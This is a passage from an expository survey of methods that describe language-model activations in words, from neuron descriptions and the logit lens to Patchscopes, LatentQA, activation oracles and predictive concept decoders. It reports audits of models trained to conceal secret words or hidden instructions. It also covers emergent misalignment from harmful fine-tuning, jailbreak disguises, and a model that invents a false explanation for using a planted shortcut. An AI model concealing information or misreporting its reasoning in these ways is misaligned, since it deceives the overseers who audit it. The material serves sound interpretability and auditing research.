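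Another approach was to describe the individual numbers in a vector, each of which is the output of one unit, or *neuron*. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 went through the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues automated this for image networks with MILAN, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). For each neuron, they collected the 15 images that activated it most and masked everything except the regions where it fired. People then described what such a set of regions had in common. According to *DeViL* (2023), which presents a later method for the same task, this produced over 50,000 descriptions. A captioner of the *Show, Attend and Tell* type learned from them to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability of a description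 $d$ for a set of regions $E$, and an LSTM learned how common each description is in general, $p(d)$. MILAN chooses the description with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

where, as *CoSy* (2024) explains, $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. *MAMI* (2024) gives the same formula without $\lambda$, in effect setting it to 1. Subtracting the second term has a similar purpose to the reward in the bird captioner, since it penalises descriptions that would fit almost any neuron. If "parts of animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, it scores 0.7. "Dogs' faces", at 0.04 and 0.002, scores 3.0 and wins, though it is less probable for these regions.

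*DeViL* compared its descriptions and MILAN's with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN averaged 0.362, DeViL 0.382 and an ordinary captioner trained on the same descriptions 0.381. These scores measure agreement with people who looked at the same top 15 images for each neuron, and a neuron may well respond to things those images don't show.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 excerpts on which a neuron was active, and it wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of a new text. Each explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language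 Models*, 2024).

Suppose a neuron responds only to "rain", with an activation of 8, and GPT-4 explains it as responding to words about weather. For "we expect rain and snow", GPT-4 then predicts activations of 9 for both "rain" and "snow" and 0 for the other words. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.61, even though half of the predicted activation is on "snow", which the neuron does not respond to.

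OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* announced explanations for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. The company also wrote that the vast majority scored poorly, in the announcement that AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024) reproduces. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best 0.6% of the explanations, about 1,800 in all. The neurons were active only 64% of the time when their explanations implied they would be. The audit also changed the neurons' activations and found little or no sign that the neurons played the causal role their explanations suggested.

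Even an accurate neuron explanation, such as "responds to words about rain", only summarises one unit's behaviour over thousands of texts. To learn what the model has computed at one word of one text, a reader needs a description of the whole activation vector at that word. Combining thousands of neuron descriptions would be a bad way to produce one, because most of them are poor.

### Mapping an image vector into a language model

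By 2022, language models could write fluently about almost anything, so it made sense to use one as the decoder. The difficulty is that a language model expects the vectors of its own words. Jack Merullo and colleagues showed in 2022 that a very simple conversion can be enough for a vector from an image network. With $v$ for the image vector, they computed

$$u = Av + b$$

and gave $u$ to the language model in the place where the vectors of words normally go. They trained only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, on photographs with captions, and left both networks unchanged. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, cite this as a successful case of one model generating captions from another model's representation.

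A linear mapping can rotate and stretch a vector and mix its numbers, but it can't do much other computation. If the caption correctly mentions a dog, information about the dog was probably already in the image vector in a fairly accessible form. The result also showed that a language model can use input vectors that don't correspond to any word in its vocabulary. But because the mapping was trained on captions, the language model can still fill in whatever usually appears in captions, as the recurrent captioners did with forks and dining tables.

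### The logit lens

A vector from inside a language model doesn't need a trained mapping, because the model already turns its final-layer vector into word scores with its *unembedding matrix* $W_U$. The *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

The result is a ranked list of single tokens. For a model about to complete "The capital of France is", "Paris" might top the list from some middle layer on, which would suggest that the model had computed its answer by that layer.

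The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same way as the last one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that its accuracy falls substantially in early layers and that its output is often hard to interpret. The *tuned lens* improves on the logit lens by first predicting the final vector from the current one, using a linear mapping trained separately for each layer. The tuned lens still produces only single tokens. Producing a phrase or a sentence requires having the model generate text from the vector, as two methods from 2024 do.

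### SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) has a language model summarise an activation as it would a passage in its prompt. The prompt contains five placeholder tokens where a user's message would be, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". While the model processes this prompt, SelfIE overwrites the vectors at the placeholders with the activation, usually at layer 3, and the model then completes the reply. Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model, both to produce the activations and to describe them, without further training.

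The model may continue writing after it has used up the information in the activation. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that might contain only "Mount Everest", to which the model adds that it is a popular tourist attraction. They therefore score each generated token $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the tokens before it:

$$r_i = p(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - p(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

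Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.05 without it, while "attraction" has 0.40 and 0.38. Each word's score is the difference, so "Everest" scores 0.85 and "attraction" 0.02. This helps a reader tell which words come from the vector and which the model would probably have written anyway. A high score still doesn't make a word correct, since the model may respond strongly to a vector it misinterprets.

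To test whether SelfIE's text was correct, Chen and colleagues used short descriptions of events in a text-based game. Each description stated or implied the condition of an object. They took the activation at the last mention of the object and had the model choose between two conditions. SelfIE was correct for about 60% to 80% of the 3,400 examples, depending on the layer the activation came from, which was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Smaller versions of the model often did not follow the instruction. The version with 7 billion parameters gave an answer other than the two options 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the largest version.

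Chen and colleagues conclude that the interpretations are faithful to the information in the activations. The experiment supports this for a choice between two options, where guessing would be right half the time. It provides less evidence about the open-ended interpretations they designed SelfIE to produce, such as the explanation that the model complied with a harmful request because it took a row of exclamation marks to mean that the user was in a crisis.

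They also tested SelfIE's descriptions by intervening on the model. They prompted it to value humans above aliens, chose an activation that SelfIE described in terms of equality, and adjusted one layer to produce that activation. The share of answers that put humans first fell from 100% to 2%, compared with 95% when they chose activations at random. So the descriptions were at least good enough to find an activation with the intended effect.

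### Patchscopes, with one patch step by step

Ghandeharioun and colleagues described a general procedure that covers SelfIE's operation, the logit lens and several other methods. A source prompt $S$, a position $i$ in it, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$ together identify the vector to explain. A mapping function $f$ converts the vector, if necessary. The vector then goes into a receiving model $M^*$, which is processing a target prompt $T$, at target position $i^*$ and target layer $\ell^*$:

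$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_i).$$

The arrow means that the converted vector replaces the one already there. $M$ and $M^*$ can be the same model, and $f$ can leave the vector unchanged. The logit lens is the case where the target layer is the last one, so the model only has to compute the word scores.

One of their patches uses Vicuna 13B, an open language model, for both roles:

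1. The source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model processes it, and the procedure saves the vector at the last word, "Wales", from layer 6.
2. The target prompt contains three examples of a name followed by a short description, and then the placeholder "x".
3. The model processes the target prompt as far as layer 6, where the saved vector overwrites the vector at "x".
4. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model continues the pattern by writing a description.

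It describes Diana, gives the years of her life and mentions her beauty and humanitarian work. Repeating the patch with vectors from earlier layers gives different descriptions:

| Layer | Generated description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
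| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales |

In the first layers, the vector seems to represent only the word "Wales". As attention brings in the earlier words, the vector comes to represent the title and then the person.

The target prompt doesn't mention Diana, so the model can't have copied her name from it. But the vector may contain little more than her identity, and the later layers can supply her dates from what the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector with the help of the computation after the patch.

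The same caveat applies to their comparison with probes. They took GPT-J's vector for a name, such as a company's, from a random sentence and patched it into a prompt meant to elicit a fact about the thing named. They kept only facts that GPT-J could already produce when prompted normally. Patching was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of twelve kinds of fact and significantly less accurate on one.

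| Fact | Probe | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| A country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| The country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| The sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| The category an object belongs to | 65.6% | 54.8% |

A probe can only output names from its training examples, so it is unlikely to identify chief executives, most of whom run a single company. Patching can use all the information stored in GPT-J. It was also counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any target layer, while the probe was limited to one prediction. The comparison shows that patching is convenient when there are few labelled examples, but a correct answer doesn't show that the company's vector already contained the name of its chief executive.

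Patching also did well at showing when a model settles on its next word. With a target prompt that repeats random words (such as "cat → cat"), it predicted the model's eventual output better than the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards in all four models tested. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used patches to correct errors on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Vicuna answered 20% correctly on its own, 36% when told to think step by step and 50% with a patch that moved its intermediate answer to where the second step needed it. The test had only 46 questions, and again a question counted as correct if patching worked with any pair of layers.

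### Vectors the receiving layer never met in training

Neither SelfIE nor Patchscopes trains the language model for its new task. During ordinary training, layer 3 receives only vectors that the first two layers computed from text, but SelfIE may give it a vector from layer 60. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this works because every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so all layers come to represent information in a similar way. The logit lens relies on much the same assumption, and its poor results in early layers suggest that it holds only partly.

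Patching into the layer the vector came from avoids this mismatch, but the layers below it have already processed the placeholder "x" as an ordinary x, and the model can still attend to those earlier vectors as it generates words. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared generated descriptions of 400 people, places and other subjects with Wikipedia's, the similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. They suspect that the leftover placeholder causes the decline.

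A model that can't interpret a vector will usually still write a fluent sentence. *Faithful-Patchscopes*, a study of Patchscopes by Xilin Gong and colleagues, found that familiar word associations can override the information in the patched vector (cited in Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*). For example, given an activation from a text about a blue banana, the model might describe a yellow one. One remedy is to train the receiving model on activations paired with correct answers, as LatentQA did later in 2024. In 2026, natural language autoencoders were trained with a reward for text from which another model can reconstruct the activation.

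### Which representations a model can put into words

A language model that describes its own activations may be able to put only part of their content into words. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in 2026, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for what later layers usually do to a vector. For each layer they compute

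$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the activation at position $t$ changes the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Norm is the model's usual rescaling. Averaging is meant to identify words that the activation makes the model more likely to say in general, now or later, and to leave out effects specific to one prompt. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

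When the model was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". Some connection between the J-lens and the model's answers is unsurprising, because the J-lens is built from effects on output words.

In the more informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full vector for a concept into two parts. The first was the best approximation from 16 J-lens directions, which typically held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the second was the remainder. They scaled both to the same size and repeated the exchange. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the first part and in only 5% with the remainder. They also injected each part while the model was reading a prompt, then asked whether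 it had detected an implanted thought. The model often named the concept after they injected the first part, but seldom after they injected the remainder. SelfIE uses a similar setup, so its descriptions probably also depend mainly on a small part of each activation.

The model can use information that does not appear in the J-lens. When the next word of a passage had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. It did appear when the model was asked what part of speech would come next. A description based on what the model is ready to say could therefore leave out information the model uses to produce its output.

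The basic J-lens gives only single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gong, Huang and Wang extended it to phrases with Concept Lens. In their example, a model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon", and the J-lens shows only "black". Concept Lens uses such tokens as first words, and the model, given the original prompt, completes them into candidate phrases. To score a candidate, the method puts it in a standard prompt with an instruction to remember it, followed by a sentence about Paris. It extracts a vector for the candidate from the model's activations over that sentence and measures how closely the vector's direction matches that of the original activation.

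Across five models and 2,400 questions, the expected phrase was among the ten best matches in some middle layer 36.6% of the time. The R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers, raised this to 54.5%. When Gong, Huang and Wang added the expected phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of questions, so most failures occurred because the phrase was not among the candidates. They also replaced one phrase's vector with another's. The answer associated with the new phrase then entered the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with at most 5% for random directions.

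The model sees the original prompt when it proposes candidates, so it can infer a phrase from the prompt even if that phrase is absent from the activation. Only the scoring step guards against this. Gong, Huang and Wang checked that step by keeping the candidates fixed and changing the activation, and the ranking changed as expected. They caution that the model's computation may not represent even a phrase that a question seems to require, such as "black hole".

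## Language models trained to answer questions about activations, 2024 to 2025

SelfIE and Patchscopes interpret activations with a language model that has not been trained for the task. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) added this training by framing the task as question answering. The model, called a verbalizer, receives activations and a question in ordinary English and learns to produce the right answer, much as vision-language models learn from questions about images.

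### How LatentQA obtains its answers

Activations do not come with correct answers to questions about them, so Pan and colleagues first give the target model a known property. They put an instruction, the *control prompt*, before an ordinary user message. Attention carries information from the instruction to later positions, so the activations at the user's message should reflect it. A proprietary language model writes the control prompt and the questions and answers about it, as Barez and colleagues describe.

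A full training example looks like this (the wording is invented):

- Control prompt: "Answer every question as a pirate would."
- User message: "What should I cook tonight?"
- Target model's reply: "Arr, a fish stew, matey."
- Question for the verbalizer: "How will the assistant speak?"
- Correct answer: "Like a pirate."

The target model processes the text. Its activations at layer 15, about halfway through the model, then replace the vectors of placeholder tokens at layer 0 of the verbalizer, and the question follows as normal text.

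If the verbalizer receives activations from the control prompt, it can succeed by recovering the word "pirate", and if it receives them from the reply, it can infer the answer from "Arr" and "matey". The most useful examples mask both and supply only the activations at "What should I cook tonight?", because those words are the same whether or not the model is about to talk like a pirate. The training data includes all three cases.

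With $H$ for the activations, $q$ for the question and $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ for the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises

$$L(H, q, a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t}).$$

The verbalizer is trained with the same objective as an image captioner, with activations in place of a photograph. Suppose it gives the words "Like", "a" and "pirate" probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.51 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.92. If it learns to raise the last probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.84. The first two words are easy to guess from the question, so nearly all the improvement the activations can provide is in predicting the third.

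The answer used as correct in training comes from the control prompt, and nobody checks it against the activation. If the target model ignores an instruction to talk like a pirate and is about to recommend a stew in plain English, training still rewards the answer "Like a pirate".

### Reading and steering with the same loss

Pan and colleagues used the trained verbalizer to extract facts about things named in a text and to uncover the system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern a model's behavior in a conversation. Extracting facts this way has the same weakness as the fact tests in Patchscopes, because the verbalizer can supply facts it learned in its own training.

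The loss can also steer the target model. The experimenter fixes a question and the answer they would like to be true, written $a^*$, and calculates how the activations would have to change to make that answer more probable:

$$H \leftarrow H - \eta\, \nabla_H L(H, q, a^*),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To make a model more cheerful, one could use the question "What is the assistant's mood?" and the answer "Cheerful". Unlike ordinary steering, this needs no contrasting inputs, only a sentence. Pan and colleagues applied the idea to reducing a model's preference for stereotyped sentences and to controlling the sentiment of its text.

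Gradient descent can settle on any change that makes the verbalizer give the desired answer, even one that doesn't affect the target model's behaviour. The evidence therefore has to come from the text the target model then writes. If that text becomes more cheerful, the verbalizer has at least learned to associate "cheerful" with something in the activations that affects behaviour.

### Activation Oracles

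A verbalizer trained only on questions about control prompts may not answer other questions well. In *Activation Oracles*, published in December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalizers on a much broader mixture of data and tested them on tasks far from those in training. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the target model trained to answer free-form questions about the target's activations.

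The oracle's prompt states which layer the activations come from, contains one placeholder token per activation, and ends with the question. At the output of layer 1 (the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0), the procedure adds each activation $a_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{a_i}{\lVert a_i \rVert}.$$

The bars denote the length of a vector, so the activation keeps its direction but is rescaled to the length of the vector already there. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the vectors, as LatentQA does, but during training the placeholder vectors grew to about 20 times their normal length at layer 0 and 100,000 times at layer 1. Adding the activation with a matched length prevented this growth. On Llama-3.3-70B, the largest open model they tested, injecting at layer 0 instead of layer 1 reduced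 performance by 1% to 11%, depending on the task.

The fine-tuning uses *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves every weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, but $B$ and $A$ together have only about 524,000. With the correction switched off, the oracle is the target model again, so a single copy in memory can produce the activations and then be trained to describe them. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B. In the version for Claude Haiku 3.5, all the weights change, among other differences.

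The training data has three parts, with a million examples in total:

| Task | Examples | Activations supplied | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | half from a whole section of the prompt, half from 1 to 3 neighbouring tokens | how the model will behave, from Pan and colleagues' data |
| Classification | 336,000 | two-thirds from one token near the end, the rest from up to 50 | yes or no, for example on whether a review is negative |
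| Surrounding text | 600,000 | half from one token, half from up to 50 in a row | the 1 to 50 tokens just before or just after |

Activations come from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model. The classification examples mostly use a single activation because a long sequence of activations would allow *text inversion*, where the oracle recovers the passage and then classifies the recovered text. Predicting the surrounding text could be the largest part of the training data because the answers come from the documents themselves and need no human labels.

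### What each kind of training data adds

Karvonen and colleagues trained some oracles on the system-prompt questions alone, some on those questions plus classification, and some on the full training mixture. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture gave the best result in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

The benefit of training on the full mixture, rather than on the system-prompt questions alone, varied widely. On three tests where a model conceals something, an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions matched the best earlier methods that look inside the model, within the margin of error. But its results were sensitive to the learning rate, the size of the training steps. One setting scored 91% on a test about the user's gender, and the next best scored 65%. Training on the full mixture gave stable results over a wide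 range of settings. On Qwen3-8B, the oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions did poorly at finding a secret word, and adding the other two parts of the mixture brought large gains.

Adding tasks also adds training examples, so a further comparison on Qwen3-8B held the total at 400,000 examples. Using 60% of them for predicting surrounding text improved most scores, although it left fewer questions with labelled answers. Increasing the total to a million improved them again. Variety and quantity therefore both helped, at least for this model.

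### A model with a secret word

To test an oracle, researchers need a target model with information that they know but that its text doesn't state. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced such a model organism, based on the party game Taboo. Researchers fine-tune a language model on conversations in which it gives hints about a word and a player tries to guess it. The model learns not to reveal the word, even when the player guesses correctly. The word never appears in the model's turns in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

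*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested whether each model really had the right word by asking it for a hint so obvious that someone could guess the word from it alone. The paper collected 1,000 hints per condition, used GPT-4 to rate how clearly each pointed to the intended word, and compared them with hints from an ordinary Gemma 2 9B that had the word in its prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues give the Taboo model the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" They take the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model generates a reply, then give it to the oracle and ask for the secret word. The oracle was trained on activations from the original Gemma model, not from the fine-tuned Taboo model.

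The same suite includes two other tests. In one, the target model has information about the user's gender but won't state it. In the other, called Secret Side Constraint, it follows a hidden instruction that it is supposed to conceal. The oracle matched or beat the best earlier method on the secret word test and on the gender test, where its accuracy was 97%. On Secret Side Constraint, it did worse than a method that doesn't use the model's internal states. That method writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which often makes it reveal the instruction.

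These are good results for a tool that needs only a question in English, but the comparison slightly favored the oracle. The scores for the other methods come from the original study. Karvonen and colleagues tried different selections of activations for the oracle and report the best, which was a single token for the secret word and the whole sequence for the other two. They acknowledge that an auditor who doesn't know the answer couldn't choose this way, and recommend the whole sequence as a default.

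The secret word is also not very deeply hidden. The best earlier internal method for finding it used the logit lens, which can only read out single tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026) found traces in the output too. In a model whose word was "smile", "selfies" and "photographs" were among the most frequent of the next words that fine-tuning had made more likely. An oracle that finds the word has decoded real information, since "smile" appears nowhere in the prompt, but a secret that takes more than one word to state would be a harder test.

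### Invented people and bad advice

PersonaQA, another test, uses facts that exist only in the model's weights. The researchers invented 100 people and randomly assigned each a country, favourite food, favourite sport and other attributes, so that a name gives no clue to the rest. They fine-tuned models on 500 short texts about each person. The target model then reads only "My name is" and the name, and the oracle has to state, for example, the person's favourite food.

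On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for a model without oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures are low, but the fine-tuned models weren't very reliable on the facts either. They correctly answered over 80% of open questions but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for two of the open models did better than the target models on the yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may access information that the target struggles to use. If so, an oracle may correctly answer a question that its target model couldn't.

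The last audit concerns six models fine-tuned on harmful advice. They were made from two base models and three kinds of data: risky financial advice, encouragement of extreme sports, and bad medical advice. Such data can cause *emergent misalignment*, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in other areas, for example by recommending self-harm. Half the training examples for these models were ordinary chat, which mostly prevented this. Only one of the six gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a notable rate, 18%.

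In this audit, the researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's over the first ten tokens, gave the oracle the result, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. The oracle had seen nothing like this input in training. An agent based on GPT-5 received ten of the oracle's answers, questioned both models, and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. The set-up and a five-point scale follow *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

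The oracle averaged about 2 points, the same as that paper's own method, which combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only talk to the models scored slightly lower. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 was close to the maximum because the models showed so little general misalignment. I read the result less favourably, because the models still gave risky financial advice and 3 points required only the subject and a hint that something was wrong.

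### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle receives the complete activation and is itself a capable language model, so it can draw conclusions that the target model did not. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, a target model represents several details about a user without combining them. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics might combine them and answer that the user is Irish.

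Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict what the answering model receives. An *encoder* first reduces each activation to a short list of active concepts, without access to the question. A *decoder*, which is a copy of the target model with a LoRA correction, receives only this list and the question. For an activation $a$, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

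Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction that stands for one concept, and the product gives every concept a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, scores of 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and −1.0 would become 3.1, 0, 2.4 and 0. $W_{\text{emb}}$ then turns this list into a vector that the decoder takes as input. The actual encoder has 32,768 concepts and keeps 16 per token. It reads layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the decoder receives the result at layer 0.

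Nobody chooses the concepts. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle piece, and the decoder has to predict the third piece, $s_1, \ldots, s_{16}$:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, a'_1, \ldots, a'_{16}).$$

The encoder and decoder are trained together, so training favours concepts that help predict what comes next. Without a second loss term, many concepts would stop being used. In one run, nearly a third no longer ranked in the top 16 for any activation. The second term moves such concepts towards activations for which they nearly make the top 16, and it kept over 90% of concepts active.

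In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as their marital status. The dataset, SynthSys, improves on LatentQA's labels by keeping a conversation only if the target model's answers to several questions are consistent with the assumption, so the label reflects the model's behaviour as well as the prompt.

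### What the decoder found

Huang and colleagues left gender and age out of the second stage, then tested the decoder on them. With enough web text in the first stage, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA verbalizer given the complete activations. A version that used concepts from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, did poorly. The concepts evidently have to be learned together with the decoder that uses them.

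They also tested three kinds of unusual behaviour. In the first, 50 harmful requests came wrapped in prompts that trick the model into complying. When the request was disguised as a lesson in a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method in the main comparison stayed below 30%. For another disguise, which splits the request into separate words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the concept list had omitted important information. The decoder receives activations from the prompt, and the dream prompt states the request in plain words. If the decoder mentions a bomb, that may simply reflect the prompt's wording, so it doesn't show that the activations represented what the target model was about to do.

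In the second test, the target model had to find a very large prime, such as the 9,950th, and was given the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". It could not answer without the hint. When asked directly whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often, especially without the bottleneck, and LatentQA did so almost as often. Again, the hint was in the text that the activations came from.

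The third test avoids this problem. The researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the activations for a user message that was just "Hi." The message didn't mention the concept, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did, although its training had included no altered activations.

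### What the bottleneck guarantees

The decoder has access to the activations only through the listed concepts, so all its information about a particular input comes from them. A researcher can look up which concepts were active and read a description of each, written by a separate automated procedure from texts that strongly activate it. An oracle's answer cannot be traced in a comparable way.

Interpreting the concepts behind an answer still takes judgement. In one example, the system message implied that the user was male, and the decoder was given activations from a question about hormones. The relevant concepts were described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", though neither name was in the text. These concepts may respond to something broader than their descriptions suggest, or the decoder may have inferred the gender from them. The bottleneck limits the decoder's evidence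 but not what it infers from that evidence, so it could still infer the Irish user's nationality from a list of separate clues.

With 16 concepts per token, the list for a 16-token passage can contain up to 256 concepts. Each concept also has a numerical strength, which can carry more information than its name.

Huang and colleagues used the decoder's active concepts to check a surprising answer. Llama refused 50 harmful requests and usually gave the user's safety as its reason. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. They count this as independent support but accept that they can't directly test why a refusal occurred. The support is weak because the same description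 begins with "tokens like '.'", and a concept that responds to full stops may be active for almost any prompt, so a comparison with harmless requests would have been useful.

The evidence is stronger for a second case, Llama's frequent error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates for about 30% of such comparisons, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier found neurons related to dates and corrected the error by suppressing them, which shows that dates matter to the computation. The concept list alone could not have shown this.

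### Questions for which no answer exists

All three methods train models on questions whose answers researchers already had. The answers come from an instruction that someone wrote, a label in an existing dataset, or an assumption planted in a conversation. Predicting nearby text removes the need for labels, but the answer is then a piece of the document, which doesn't show how the model interpreted it. If a model has formed a plan that nobody suspects, researchers can't create a training example that pairs its activations with a sentence about that plan.

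In such cases, a verbalizer has to generalise beyond its training, and Barez and colleagues list whether it can among LatentQA's open problems. The best evidence that it can is that oracles found secret words in models whose activations they had never received in training. The user also has to ask the right question. Anthropic's summary points out that an oracle answers only what it is asked, whereas a sparse autoencoder can in principle reveal something unexpected. The tests have the same limitation, since researchers could score an answer only because they had planted the secret themselves. Karvonen and colleagues add that their fine-tuned models each differ from the original in a few narrow ways, while training a commercial model changes many things at once.

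## Whether the answers come from the activation or from the verbalizer

Suppose a target model reads "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a verbalizer given its activations answers that the currency is the New Zealand dollar. The verbalizer may have decoded "dollar" from the target model's own computation. But it could also have used text inversion to recover the words "New Zealand" and supplied the currency from its own training, or, if the question suggested an answer, repeated it. In the last two cases the answer is correct, but an ordinary language model could have produced it from the text alone.

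In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether Patchscopes and LatentQA provide any information beyond what the target model's input and output already give.

### Questions that need only the text

Li and colleagues began with the kind of fact test used as evidence for both methods. A text mentions a country, food, athlete, product or star, and the question is about a related fact, such as the country's currency. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, two open models, each served as both target and verbalizer. For comparison, they gave the same model the text and the question without any activations.

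| Method | Input besides the question | Correct, Llama | Correct, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | activations for the whole text | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | one activation | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | the text | 64% | 68% |

With Llama, LatentQA did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and positions but worse on the countries that foods come from. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, which favoured LatentQA because its training teaches short answers. Patchscopes again had one attempt for each layer it could patch into. Its scores were also unstable. Patchscopes' average with Llama rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues ran the same calculations one after another instead of in parallel.

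The verbalizers used the activations, since they had no other access to the text. But an ordinary model can score as well by reading the text, so a high score on this test isn't evidence that the verbalizers' answers contain information that the text doesn't provide.

### Recovering the text from activations

Text inversion can explain these scores only if the activations contain enough of the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. The models reproduced the text almost word for word when given the activations for every token, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. When given only the last token's activation, they usually kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

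An ordinary Llama model then answered the same questions from the reconstructed texts. It averaged 64% with texts reconstructed from all the activations, the same as LatentQA. With texts that the better of two inversion models reconstructed from one activation, it answered about 30% correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. Patchscopes scored only about 10% when it was also limited to a single layer and a single attempt.

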